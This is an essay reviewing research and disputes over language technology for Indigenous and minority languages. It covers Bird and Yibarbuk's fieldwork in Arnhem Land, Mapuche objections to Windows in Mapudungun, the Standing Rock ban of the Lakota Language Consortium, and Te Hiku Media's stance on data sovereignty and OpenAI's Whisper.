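*Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) opens with an example of technologists treating a language as data. A speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations, but had no use for the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary and no need to talk to a speaker, because the aim was to simulate a language nobody knew anything about. Bird replies that there is always at least a word list, and often someone who speaks the language. He argues that ignoring them pushes aside the people a community regards as authorities.

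Bird also thinks technologists misread why languages decline. Governments in Australia punished children for speaking Aboriginal languages, and technology does not address that injustice or its effects. He quotes Callum Clayton-Dixon, an Anaiwan man who drew applause at a meeting on digital tools when he said that "you don't revive a language with an app".

So far this is mainly an objection to how technologists work. A team could consult the right people, treat them well and still build a speech recogniser. To show that the recogniser may be the wrong thing to build, Bird needs a further claim about how people use their languages.

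Bird wrote with Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder who speaks 16 languages and chaired the boards of a local school and a ranger organisation. They divide the world's languages into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and about 6,500 oral languages, which people use mainly among themselves. Kunwinjku has about 2,000 speakers, who use Aboriginal English with outsiders. If they can already use Aboriginal English for clinics, banks and websites, they gain little from a tool that translates what they hear and read there into Kunwinjku.

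They also argue that *kunwok*, the Kunwinjku word for language, includes stories, knowledge and the land to which these belong, as well as words and grammar. When people in the community talk about teaching *kunwok*, they usually mean teaching someone to take part in local life, and a large collection of transcribed sentences is not much use for that.

On this basis, Bird (2024) recommends in *Must NLP be Extractive?* that developers aim speech recognition and machine translation at contact languages, which people use with outsiders, and properly support the local varieties of those languages. For the 6,500 oral languages, he recommends building tools that help people learn from one another.

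Bird opens with the example of a woman in Switzerland who might learn about ancestral food from her grandmother in Nigeria. A scholar who knew the woman suggested a translation app. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yoruba dialects it would use, and how it would handle ingredients that have no English name. The woman already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more, so Bird sketched an assistant that would support her and her grandmother as they talked. The idea is sensible, but neither he nor the scholar seems to have asked the two women which they would prefer.

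### What Bird and Yibarbuk made instead

Bird's plan to collect a million words failed, and only later did he have a theory to explain why. People did not turn up to record stories, or they changed the subject and politely drifted away. He then ran six two-week workshops on language and technology over three years. People liked discussing words and their cultural meanings, but they soon tired of transcribing. They cared about passing on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers, and they kept recruiting him to help with that. He was a newcomer himself, and the tools that came out of this were for teaching him.

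In Arnhem Land everyone has a place in a kinship system, and people find it rude if a newcomer calls out their first name. Bird built an app to help him address people correctly. It paired a photo of each person with the right kin terms, but taking a new acquaintance's portrait felt too uncomfortable. It took another year to find the solution, which was to take a selfie together and record a short conversation about how the two of them were related.

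To learn vocabulary, Bird used an ordinary voice recorder on his phone. While working with someone, he would say a phrase, often wrongly, and record the correction with an English translation. Each recording lasted 10 to 15 seconds. He named each file after its English meaning so that he could try to recall the Kunwinjku from the name and then listen to check. He used a number at the start of the file name to move phrases he knew well further down the list. Yibarbuk writes that people preferred this to watching Bird write everything in notebooks.

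The third tool was a set of guided tours. Local people already showed visitors around Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, to keep them away from sacred sites and dangerous animals. Bird recorded eight people giving him a tour of the same 18 places, totalling an hour and 41 minutes. A learner can walk the route again with the recording and work out from the surroundings what the speaker is describing. Bird kept the recordings private to the community because this was the only way he could be sure of telling people truthfully how their recordings would be used.

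Many of the guides appreciated that the tours required no writing. A recent spelling standard for Kunwinjku had made people less confident, because they now knew there was a correct way to write that they had not learned. German dialect speakers made a similar complaint about spellcheckers.

Everyone Bird asked was eager to give a tour, after years in which hardly anyone would record a story. He attributes this to the design, which respected what people knew and let them decide what to teach. That is plausible, but by then people also knew him well, he had a place in the kinship system, and he paid the guides the standard rate for cultural work. He might have collected more stories if he had waited a few years before asking.

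The tools also mainly helped an outsider to learn. Bird and Yibarbuk acknowledge this and say they have begun to explore how newcomers' learning can encourage older people to teach the young as well. They write that Yibarbuk saw promise for the school and the rangers in Bird's original offer of help with literacy, access to information and revitalisation, although the wider community showed little interest in it. Even in this community, then, people's interest depended partly on whether they were thinking about daily life or about running a local institution.

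### Speech technology for Aboriginal English

If Bird is right about contact languages, Australian developers should be working on Aboriginal English. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro et al., 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia that does this. About 80% of First Nations people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, which has its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Speakers of Standard English find some varieties mostly unintelligible. Researchers have paid it little attention, partly because many people dismiss it as bad English and partly because they consider ancestral languages a more important part of the world's heritage.

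Hutchinson and colleagues argue that better speech recognition could help speakers dictate messages, read accurate voicemail transcripts and get through automated phone lines at banks and government offices. Some of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed had also stressed contact languages, because many communities use them to get healthcare, education and work. But Hutchinson and colleagues did not measure how many speakers want the technology. They write that little research exists on what speakers need, and ask whether some would rather switch to standard English when they talk to a machine.

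Google chose the project's goal, but Indigenous people have had a large role in carrying it out. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar woman who grew up speaking Aboriginal English, is one of the project's leaders. All the fieldworkers are First Nations people, and an Indigenous committee advises on how to collect and share the recordings. The university keeps the recordings, and Google will own any models it builds from them.

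The project also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. The usual measure, word error rate, compares the software's output with a reference text and counts every difference as a mistake. It would mark "Black" as an error where the speaker's community writes "Blak", a spelling that some Indigenous Australians use deliberately. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to accept common variants and to interview Aboriginal people about how closely a transcript should follow what they said. This matters to speakers personally because earlier research found that speakers of minority varieties may blame themselves, rather than the software, when speech recognition fails.

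### Does the argument work for larger languages?

Reviewers have often told Bird that findings from one remote place may not apply elsewhere. He and Yibarbuk reply that qualitative research shouldn't be required to generalise, and that the lesson anyone can use is to start with a language's speakers. This is a reasonable defence of their fieldwork, but Bird's 2024 paper also makes a claim about 6,500 languages, and that claim needs to hold outside Arnhem Land.

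It depends on a community's members not reading and writing their own language much, and on their having another language that works well enough for dealing with outsiders. Neither condition holds everywhere. The oral languages in Bird and Yibarbuk's count include 1,637 that Ethnologue rates as "developing", with a median of 34,100 speakers. This rating means that a language already has some standardised literature, even if few people use it. Mager and colleagues point out that speakers of Quechua and of Wixarika, a Mexican language, write private messages and make memes in their languages.

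The hospitals and government offices that Mager's participants mentioned are harder for Bird to account for, because he expects people to use a contact language there. Some patients may not know Spanish well enough to describe their symptoms, and others may feel that they should not have to use it. Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which, according to Mager and colleagues, obliges the state to translate official documents into them. Neither country has done so, and machine translation could help human translators do it. The Indonesian survey also found that translation and search were the most popular tools among speakers of regional languages.

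A language's number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to whether Bird's advice applies. It matters more whether they can already get what they need in another language and are content to do so. Kunwinjku speakers seem to be in that position, according to Bird and Yibarbuk. An elderly Quechua speaker who knows little Spanish is not, and a young bilingual one may want Quechua on government websites as a matter of right. Some of Bird's concerns still apply to larger languages. One of Mager's participants feared standardisation, others feared the loss of cultural meaning, and most wanted community members involved in the work, though they also wanted the translator.

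### Do interviewers get the answers they expect?

Interviewers can affect answers by being outsiders. Hutchinson and colleagues describe "gratuitous concurrence", in which Indigenous people in Australia agree with a non-Indigenous person's question even if they have not fully understood it. Some researchers have avoided direct questions by yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling. Hutchinson and colleagues decided against open-ended yarning for their recordings because it tends to bring up culturally sensitive stories that a company like Google should not have. They chose prompts and storyboards on general topics instead. Gratuitous concurrence could inflate support for a tool when a developer asks, or agreement that technology misses the point when a critic asks. Bird's evidence is less open to this problem than a questionnaire because he watched what people did over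 several years, although he chose which events to report, and did so after changing his mind.

The studies are also less independent than they look. Liu, Mager, Cooper, Hutchinson and their colleagues all cite Bird's work, and Cooper and Hutchinson co-wrote both of the Australian papers. Cooper and colleagues recruited researchers they already knew of and asked them to suggest others, a method that tends to find people who agree with one another. All 17 say that projects must start with a community's needs, but this agreement partly reflects how they were recruited.

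However, there is good evidence that researchers' sympathy with the critique does not determine their results. Liu and colleagues wanted researchers to put communities first and doubted that the usual tools were useful to them, yet most of their teachers said yes to every tool. Mager and colleagues call for researchers to stop treating Indigenous communities as sources of data, and they were surprised by how many participants wanted machine translation. Their questionnaire was anonymous and online, so participants were under less pressure to please anyone, but an online invitation from machine translation researchers may have put off people who dislike the technology.

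Researchers from the community don't necessarily side with Bird either. *Re-educating Educated Ones (2026)* studies Chakma, a language of the Chittagong Hill Tracts in Bangladesh, and three of its researchers are Chakma people who grew up there. The team set out to identify what speakers needed and to design digital tools for learning and practising the language. The Chakma researchers are less likely than outsiders to misunderstand what people tell them, but the team had settled on digital tools before it began. A fairer test would have both insiders and outsiders ask people what they want for their language before mentioning technology.

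## Why have some communities refused archives, dictionaries and software made for them?

Communities that have refused language projects have usually objected to who controlled them, and less often to the technology. Mapuche leaders in Chile took Microsoft to court because nobody had consulted them about a version of Windows in their language. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe banned an organisation that had recorded its elders and held the copyright in the results. Some Pueblo communities in New Mexico go further and avoid writing their languages at all. Refusing to supply data or accept a tool is a deliberate decision, unlike the lack of interest that the Indonesian official described among the families who still understand Beilel.

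### Windows in Mapudungun

Around 400,000 people in Chile speak Mapudungun (also called Mapuzugun), the language of the Mapuche. In November 2003 Microsoft signed an agreement with the Chilean government that led to a Mapudungun version of Windows XP. Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido* lists the partners as the education ministry, the University of La Frontera and Conadi, the state agency for Indigenous development. Mapuche people took part, but as translators, on a team of linguists, Mapuche speakers and native transcribers that was working through 150,000 terms.

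In August 2005, a group of traditional Mapuche authorities met at Cerro Ñielol and wrote to Bill Gates about an agreement with Microsoft involving their language. Huilcaman, Antilao and colleagues (2005), *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)*, acknowledges that the agreement showed good will. The signatories objected mainly that the Chilean state and a university had given themselves the right to manage and develop a language that belongs to the Mapuche, and that the agreement went ahead without consulting them. They wanted free, prior and informed consent, and quoted a United Nations report that calls for it. They also linked the project to a long history of losing land, forests and water to outsiders, and described the language as one of the last things they still had.

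The letter's signatories also had a practical objection. They expected the software to benefit people who already had computers, while Chilean schools still denied Mapuche children a proper education in their own language. They asked Gates to revise the agreement and offered to talk.

The dispute over spelling was separate and older. Mapudungun has several alphabets, and in 2003 Conadi's council approved one of them, Azümchefe, which the Windows project used. Aucán Huilcamán, the Mapuche leader who threatened to sue, preferred the Ranguileo alphabet because he thought it was closer to the original language and free of political interests. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, called Conadi's choice hasty and said that Azümchefe misrepresents the sounds of the language. German dialect speakers had a similar worry about spellcheckers, but in Chile a state agency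 had already chosen an alphabet.

Others involved with the language supported the project. José Calfuqueo, Conadi's head of culture and education, expected it to help revitalise Mapudungun and bring it into global digital culture. Eliseo Cañulef, a linguist preparing materials for the translation, told Notife that such projects were useful to the Mapuche and that later generations could settle on a single standard.

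Microsoft's general manager in Chile, Hernán Orellana, said the aim was to narrow the gap in access to knowledge. The government made much the same case, which Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, summarises as digital inclusion for about a million Mapuche, stronger bilingual education and a better chance of survival for the language. These arguments don't address the complaint about consultation, because a project can have all these benefits and still go ahead without the agreement of the people whose language it uses.

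Microsoft presented the finished version on 30 October 2006, according to Zapata's *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario* (2006). At the launch in the southern town of Los Sauces, the company said it wanted to "open a window" onto Mapuche culture for the rest of the world. Microsoft later declined to comment on the case until the courts had resolved it.

Reports of the lawsuit conflict. Long (2006) covered it for Reuters in *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft*. According to a fuller version on the technology site Neowin, a judge in Temuco had sent the case to Santiago, where another judge would decide within two weeks whether Microsoft had a case to answer. OhmyNews, a South Korean citizen-journalism site, reported that the appeals court in Temuco agreed on 23 November to hear the complaint, which was against both Microsoft and the education ministry. It is unclear how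 the case ended, and Doyle, writing about the agreement three years later, mentions no ruling. Microsoft had launched the software before the courts considered the complaint.

Huilcamán told an interviewer that he was "not against Internet" and that speakers should decide whether their language appears there. He also wanted Chile to make Mapudungun an official language alongside Spanish, since otherwise it might end up like Latin, spoken only in universities. Doyle points out that Mapuche organisations used the internet heavily in their campaigns and that many supported free software, which anyone can inspect and change. Doyle also reports the criticism that people would have to pay Microsoft for a licence to write digitally in their own language. This is overstated, since Zapata expected the translated interface to be a free download, like the Quechua one, and people could still type Mapudungun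 in other programs. But the interface required a copy of Windows.

Osborn (2006), in *MS & Mapuche conflict re localized Windows*, asked how Microsoft could have got so far without encountering the traditional authorities, and whether its language experts were urban academics with few ties to Mapuche communities. He knew of no guide to the cross-cultural side of software localization. He also warned that a local group making free software would not necessarily understand a community any better than a multinational would.

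### Standing Rock and the Lakota Language Consortium

The Standing Rock tribe, whose reservation straddles North and South Dakota, worked with outsiders for years before banning them. Two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit that makes dictionaries, textbooks, apps and a smartphone keyboard. Ullrich began recording Delores Taken Alive, a fluent Standing Rock elder, in 2005. A year later the tribe set out to improve language teaching in its schools, with the consortium as one of its partners, as Hauff describes in *Beyond Numbers, Colors, and Animals*.

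The conflict began when Ray Taken Alive, who teaches Lakota at a high school on the reservation, sought recordings of his grandmother Delores after she died in 2020. Schafer (2024) reported his account for the Native news outlet ICT and the *Rapid City Journal*. The tribal radio station gave him its recordings, but Ullrich told him that he couldn't share the consortium's without a grant. Taken Alive began making his own lessons with other elders and posting them on Facebook. He says he used none of the consortium's material, but he soon received a notice accusing him of infringing its copyright.

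Other members of the tribe also complained that, after recording elders, running workshops and translating books with the consortium, they would have to buy the finished materials, according to Native America Calling's *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022). In May 2022 the tribal council voted unanimously to ban the consortium and its two founders from the tribe's lands, according to Timber Lake South Dakota's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium*, which also reports that other tribes had cut ties with the consortium.

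In March 2023 the two founders and Alex Fire Thunder, the consortium's Oglala Lakota director at the time, filed an ethics complaint against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, accusing them of a malicious campaign of defamation. Both could have lost their South Dakota teaching licences. Nine tribes sent letters supporting the couple, and the state education board ruled in their favour that June.

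The Oglala Sioux Tribe, whose Pine Ridge Reservation is also in South Dakota, did not send a letter. It had supported the consortium, which works with three schools at Pine Ridge. The two tribes share a language, and the consortium has made materials for it, so the technology alone cannot explain why only Standing Rock banned the consortium. Standing Rock had supplied most of the recordings, by Taken Alive's account, and a Standing Rock family had trouble getting them back.

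The dispute is also not simply between Native people and outsiders. Schafer found that Ullrich was the only non-Native member of the consortium's board. Its chair, Tipiziwin Tolman, is an enrolled member of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe (*Tipiziwin Tolman, a Standing Rock Lakota and Dakota tribal member, appointed*, 2025). But Lakota people took over the leadership well after the consortium had made its first recordings, and a change of board does not by itself change who holds the copyright.

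Lakota people also disagree about how the consortium's materials affect the language. *In Lakota Nation, people are asking* (Cala, 2024), an episode of the NPR podcast *Code Switch*, describes a debate over whether to standardise Lakota to make it easier to learn or keep its many ways of writing and speaking. In a transcript on Podchaser, a grandchild of Delores Taken Alive complains that "they're still selling my grandmother's sentences", while another person argues that dividing the Lakota people doesn't help the language.

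In October 2024 the tribal council resolved to sue for any recordings of its citizens and any works derived from them. The consortium did not answer Schafer's questions, so her article relies heavily on Taken Alive. But the consortium said on its website that it was working to transfer its data to community archives at Standing Rock and Pine Ridge, and that the tribes would permanently own all of it.

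The Lakota Language Consortium replied more fully after the tribe sued in its own court. Its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes a release that one speaker, Lyle Noisy Hawk, signed in 2007. In return for payment, he gave the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" recordings of him, in any current or future format. Ten speakers signed forms with the same wording. According to the tribe's complaint, elders earned up to $50 an hour, though Taken Alive told Schafer he did not know whether his grandmother had been paid.

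The motion adds that in October 2022, five months after the ban, the consortium sent the tribe the 12 recordings at issue, with a free and irrevocable licence to use them anywhere. If so, part of the original complaint, the lack of access, may largely have been resolved for those recordings. The tribe still decided to sue two years later. Such a licence lets the tribe use the recordings but not stop others from using them, and it leaves the consortium in control of the dictionary and textbooks.

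The tribe accuses the consortium of breaking its consultant agreements and a 2015 tribal law on cultural resources. In May 2026 the consortium asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the contract claims are too old, that the 2015 law does not apply to earlier events, and that the law does not give the tribe ownership of what its members create. mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, a summary by the consortium's lawyers, presents this last point as a defence of tribal members' freedom to share and sell their own work. The dispute began with a grandson's request for recordings and is now about whether a tribe can overrule agreements its elders made.

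Nobody at Standing Rock seems to object to recording or teaching Lakota with technology. Sitting Bull College, on the reservation, is making its own materials, and the tribe wants Lakota or Dakota to be its citizens' first language by 2045. The Lakota Language Reclamation Project, a group of activists and teachers, wants the language "open-sourced" for all Lakota and Dakota people but closed to outsiders who would copyright or profit from it without permission. An ordinary open licence provides wider access but not this control over outsiders.

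### Pueblo and Hopi restrictions on writing

Some Pueblo communities object to anyone writing their languages down. The Pueblos are Native nations, mostly in New Mexico, whose languages belong to several unrelated families. Cochiti Pueblo teaches its language, Keres, only by speaking it, a choice Regis Pecos and Rebecca Blum-Martinez describe in *The Key to Cultural Survival* (2001), their account of the community's language planning. Cochiti is trying hard to pass on Keres, so its lack of a textbook doesn't mean it is neglecting the language.

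The reason is that Pueblo communities share some religious knowledge only with people who belong to a particular group or hold a particular office, and other members of the same pueblo may have no right to know it. Someone teaching face to face can judge what each listener should hear, but anyone who picks up a book can read all of it. Leaving ceremonial words out of a dictionary helps only if the compilers know which words are ceremonial, and an ordinary word may have a second use that they are not supposed to reveal.

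Pueblo people also have historical reasons for secrecy. Spanish missionaries suppressed their ceremonies in the seventeenth century, and anthropologists later published details of rituals that communities wanted to keep private.

Yet a pueblo can restrict writing without rejecting it. In *Fixing the Books* (2015), the linguistic anthropologist Erin Debenport describes a New Mexico pueblo that chose to write its language and produced a dictionary and teaching materials, but tried to keep them from circulating outside. Debenport does not identify the pueblo and leaves its language out of the book. Most language technology depends on the kind of circulation the pueblo wanted to prevent. Software that stayed inside the pueblo might be acceptable, but it could still expose material to members who are not entitled to see it.

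The Hopi, a Pueblo people in Arizona, argued over a Hopi–English dictionary of about 30,000 entries that University of Arizona researchers had spent years making with Hopi speakers. Emory Sekaquaptewa, a Hopi scholar and judge who was one of its leading figures, wanted Hopi people to be able to read and write their language. As publication approached, the tribe's Cultural Preservation Office objected to outsiders' access to the language and the sale of a book of Hopi words, more than to any particular secret in it. The University of Arizona Press published the dictionary in 1998. Kenneth Hill, its editor-in-chief, gives his side in *On Publishing the Hopi Dictionary* (2002).

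Hopi people were on both sides of this dispute, as Mapuche and Lakota people were in theirs. The speakers who contributed had agreed to a dictionary, but their agreement did not bind the tribal office, which became closely involved, and objected, only when the book was nearly complete. Raising the issue at the start would not have guaranteed agreement, but a refusal then would have wasted much less of everyone's work.

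### The Wikipedia article on palawa kani

The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, objected to an encyclopedia article about palawa kani, a language the centre had reconstructed. British colonisation destroyed Tasmania's original languages in the nineteenth century, and no fluent speakers remain. Since the 1990s the centre has used colonists' word lists and a few early sound recordings to build palawa kani as a single language for Aboriginal Tasmanians to learn.

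The centre claimed copyright in palawa kani and asked for Wikipedia's English article on the language to be removed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, refused and kept the article online, arguing that copyright cannot stop people from using or discussing a whole language. The foundation described the request in its first transparency report (2014).

The centre had wanted Aboriginal Tasmanians to learn palawa kani before the general public used it. A revived language begins with very few competent speakers, and outsiders can easily outnumber them online, where mistakes and invented words may spread faster than anyone can correct them. Most learners don't have a good teacher to correct what they pick up from a poor article. This concern has little to do with ceremonial secrets.

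The centre has released some palawa kani place names for general use, and Tasmania has adopted some of them officially, such as kunanyi for Mount Wellington. So the centre was willing to publish parts of the language when it could choose them, which Wikipedia's editors had not let it do.

### Which refusals could better terms have prevented?

These disputes involve five main reasons for refusal, and each needs a different response. A developer can consult people before starting, return copies to families and give a community free use of the finished work. But a contract can't make ceremonial knowledge suitable for publication, and a community may still distrust a developer who has accepted every other demand.

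| Who objected | Main reasons | Technology or terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapuche leaders | No consultation; distrust after the loss of land and resources | Terms: they wanted a say in the project |
| Standing Rock Sioux Tribe | Lost access to recordings; sale of materials back to the community | Terms: the tribe makes its own materials |
| Some Pueblo communities | Secrecy of ceremonial knowledge; distrust of outsiders | Sometimes writing itself, sometimes only its circulation |
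| Hopi Cultural Preservation Office | Sale of the language; outsiders' access to it | Mostly terms, though a public dictionary was itself in doubt |
| Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre | No consultation; wish to let Aboriginal people learn first | Terms: it publishes selected words itself |

The classification simplifies a good deal. Money mattered at Standing Rock partly because people saw it as evidence of who the consortium was working for, and a free textbook might not have satisfied them if the consortium had still owned it. In Chile, consultation would probably not have ended the argument about alphabets, because any choice would have rejected somebody's spelling. *When language met law*, a 2006 post on the blog of the language archive PARADISEC, guessed that the Mapuche case was about recognition and consultation rather than money. That fits the letter to Gates, although the letter also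 claims a right to control the language, which includes the right to refuse after being consulted.

A community that refuses someone else's terms may still build the same tool itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has refused to sell its speech data but has built its own speech recognition. The clearest objection to a technology itself comes from the Cherokee survey in North Carolina, where some people thought that only humans should teach the language. Of the disputes in this section, only the Pueblo restrictions on writing resemble that objection.

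### Disputes get more attention than agreement

Five disputes cannot show how often communities refuse. Reuters reported in 2006 that Microsoft had already translated Windows into dozens of Indigenous American languages, including Mohawk, Quechua and Inuktitut, without such vocal opposition. Zapata found that many schools in Peru were using computers in Quechua. The Lakota Language Consortium says more than 20,000 students in over 60 school systems have used its materials since 2004. That count doesn't show whether the students liked the materials, but it includes far more people than the lawsuit does.

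Work on Mapudungun software also continued after the Windows dispute. CEDETi UC's *Manual de uso Mapuzungun Mew* (2022) describes a standalone program for learning the language, made at a Chilean university with the voices of children, adults and elders. People evidently agreed to make these recordings, though such projects attract less attention than the accusation of piracy against Bill Gates.

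A lack of protest is weak evidence of consent, however. A speaker may never learn that a company has used a recording, or may object and have nobody to complain to. Standing Rock has a council that can ban an organisation and a court that can hear a lawsuit, while most language communities have neither. Journalists and researchers may also never hear about quiet refusals, such as when an elder turns down a linguist at the door or a pueblo decides against a dictionary before anyone starts one.

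## Does it matter who controls the data and the tools?

Control matters a great deal to some communities, though it is hard to separate from trust. The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where in 2018 two organisations wanted recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, for the same kind of software. About 2,500 people gave recordings to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, which then publicly opposed an American company that was offering to pay speakers for theirs. But Iceland and the Canadian territory of Nunavut both chose to work with American companies, even though the companies own the resulting software. Some communities therefore accept outside control, and it seems to matter whether their own institutions chose the partner.

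### How Te Hiku collected 310 hours of speech

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five local tribes. It built up a large archive of elders talking on air, and families brought in their own cassettes for safekeeping. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) traces the organisation's digital work to a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers confirmed that Te Hiku's purpose was to help the region's own form of Māori grow. About 84% of the tribes' members live elsewhere, so the recordings had to go online. Te Hiku built its own website for them because YouTube's terms would have let Google make new products from anything Te Hiku uploaded.

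Learners also needed transcripts, and only a handful of people knew the old idioms well enough to write them. Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser to help, but it lacked the transcribed audio to train one. It therefore asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which gave it recordings that already had transcripts. This let people contribute even if they couldn't transcribe an elder's speech.

Te Hiku invited community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, to send in recordings, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent the most. About 2,500 people recorded 310 hours in ten days, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's Hawaiian chief technology officer, puts the total at 320 hours in *Big Tech Won't Revitalize Indigenous Languages*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. He adds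 that Mozilla's Common Voice took about five months to collect 1,000 hours of English. Te Hiku collected speech almost five times as fast, in a language with a tiny fraction of the speakers.

By June 2018 Te Hiku had a working speech recogniser, built with Mozilla's free software, which Mahelona says got about 15% of words wrong. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate later fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The 27% figure is higher than Mahelona's, probably because Te Hiku's later test uses interviews and conversation, which are harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud.

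One contributor, the educator Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. Komene told the Pulitzer Center it was important that Te Hiku had promised to act as a guardian while speakers kept ownership of their audio. Other contributors may have cared more about the prize, or about beating a rival canoe team. Te Hiku had also been broadcasting to these communities for 28 years, so a company that promised speakers the same ownership could still have collected far less.

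### Lionbridge's offer

In August 2018, 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* reported that Lionbridge, an American translation company, wanted to pay te reo speakers to help it develop speech recognition. Mahelona says it offered about $45 an hour and in some cases raised the offer to $90. Peter-Lucas Jones, then Te Hiku's general manager, objected that companies like Lionbridge translate apps into Indigenous languages and "sell that back". Lionbridge replied that technology often leaves out minority languages, that its work would help te reo develop, and that the company completely opposed cultural appropriation.

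Lionbridge was approaching individual speakers, so Te Hiku could oppose the offer but not refuse it for them. It is unclear how many accepted, and some of those who had just recorded for Te Hiku may have taken Lionbridge's money too. The dispute is therefore good evidence of what Te Hiku's leaders thought, but weaker evidence of what the 2,500 contributors thought. Te Hiku has since turned down several companies directly, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

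Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology and data, was unconvinced. *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* praises Te Hiku's work but says Te Hiku had a "conflict of interest" in speaking out, because it was competing with a larger company to digitise the same language. Taiuru says Māori have sold dictionaries and kept new terminology to themselves for years, and that nobody complains until a Māori-owned business is under threat. Te reo is also an official language that the state spends heavily on promoting, and many people have fought for everyone to use it.

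Te Hiku has a conflict of interest, but that does not make its argument wrong. Anyone who thinks the profits from a language should go to its people will want those people to have a business that earns those profits. Mahelona says openly that there is money in te reo technology and that Māori should have it.

Taiuru also objects more fundamentally to recording voices for computers at all, and local control would not remove that objection. He calls Māori speech recognition a form of colonisation and commercialisation whether or not Māori build it. He recalls a story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash and uses it against her wishes. He takes the story to mean that people cannot get their voices back or control who uses them. Calling speech recognition colonisation is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that nobody can colonise te reo.

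### Which outsiders does Te Hiku work with?

Te Hiku relies heavily on foreign technology. It started with Mozilla's software, then moved to a toolkit from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the resulting speech recogniser is 92% accurate. Te Hiku trains its models on Nvidia chips in an old building in Kaitaia. RNZ, the national public broadcaster, announced a partnership with Te Hiku and a national sound archive to develop transcription for te reo and New Zealand English. Te Hiku also takes government money. It does not hand its recordings over to a company under any of these arrangements, and it seems unwilling to do so.

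Even that limit may change, because Jones and Mahelona expect to eventually need large companies to get te reo onto everyone's phone. They have written a licence that requires any partner to pass the benefits back to Māori.

Other Māori institutions had already tried working with a large company. In 2017 the Māori Language Commission, a public body, ran a campaign called Say It Tika with Google and Vodafone to fix the pronunciation of Māori place names. People contributed more than 67,000 names, according to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022). Google then told its partners that it could not fix the pronunciations because its voice platform could not recognise te reo. In Te Ao Māori News' *Google fails to deliver campaign promise to fix Maori pronunciation* (2022), the commission's head, Ngahiwi Apanui, said they had assumed Google would develop a Māori or Polynesian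 language platform.

Many people were willing to help Google, although marking place names is a much smaller request than giving it their voices. Still, the campaign makes it hard to argue that Māori in general reject outside companies. It also shows a practical advantage of local control, since Te Hiku could decide for itself that te reo was worth the work.

Owning the tools did not immediately create demand for them among Māori developers. Mahelona says that when Te Hiku's tools were ready, more than ten non-Māori developers asked for access, but Māori were not lining up. He attributes this to how few Māori work in technology, which is why Te Hiku gives Māori developers preference. Speakers could also use the tools, and had been asking Te Hiku for captions and transcribed archives.

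### Te Hiku's tests of Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The audio included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first model. Te Hiku's staff responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They mainly asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build on the data and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI did not respond to Context.

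Te Hiku also tried to improve Whisper by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on a smaller, better-chosen set of te reo and New Zealand English recordings from Te Hiku's own collection. According to Best of AI's summary of the experiment, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the fine-tuned version made far fewer errors, added punctuation and followed the speaker's exact words more closely. Te Hiku still said it would not use such a model in production, because of how OpenAI had obtained the original data and the harm that outsiders' tools could do to Indigenous languages.

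Te Hiku's refusal is stronger evidence than the Lionbridge dispute that control matters separately from quality. Te Hiku had used its own data to make the model work much better and could have run it on its own machines, but still turned it down. However, Te Hiku already had its own recogniser, so it lost little by refusing. A community with no alternative might decide differently.

Te Hiku also objects to the quality of outside tools. Mahelona says OpenAI offers a language through its paid service if Whisper gets fewer than half the words wrong on FLEURS, a public test. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) assessed the Māori part of FLEURS as they would a student's work. They found only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly, and beginners' mistakes in the grammar. The translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for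 physical or emotional weight.

Te Hiku built its own test from 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As its model got better at recognising native speakers like these, it got worse on FLEURS. A developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the model was getting worse overall.

More recent results for Whisper are better, at least for recordings that are mostly in English. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested it on interviews that mixed English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo. The best version got about 12% of words wrong overall, though some versions did badly at detecting and transcribing the non-English passages. The paper concludes that Whisper is good enough for a first draft. That is enough for historians who plan to correct the transcript, but learners may not know what to correct.

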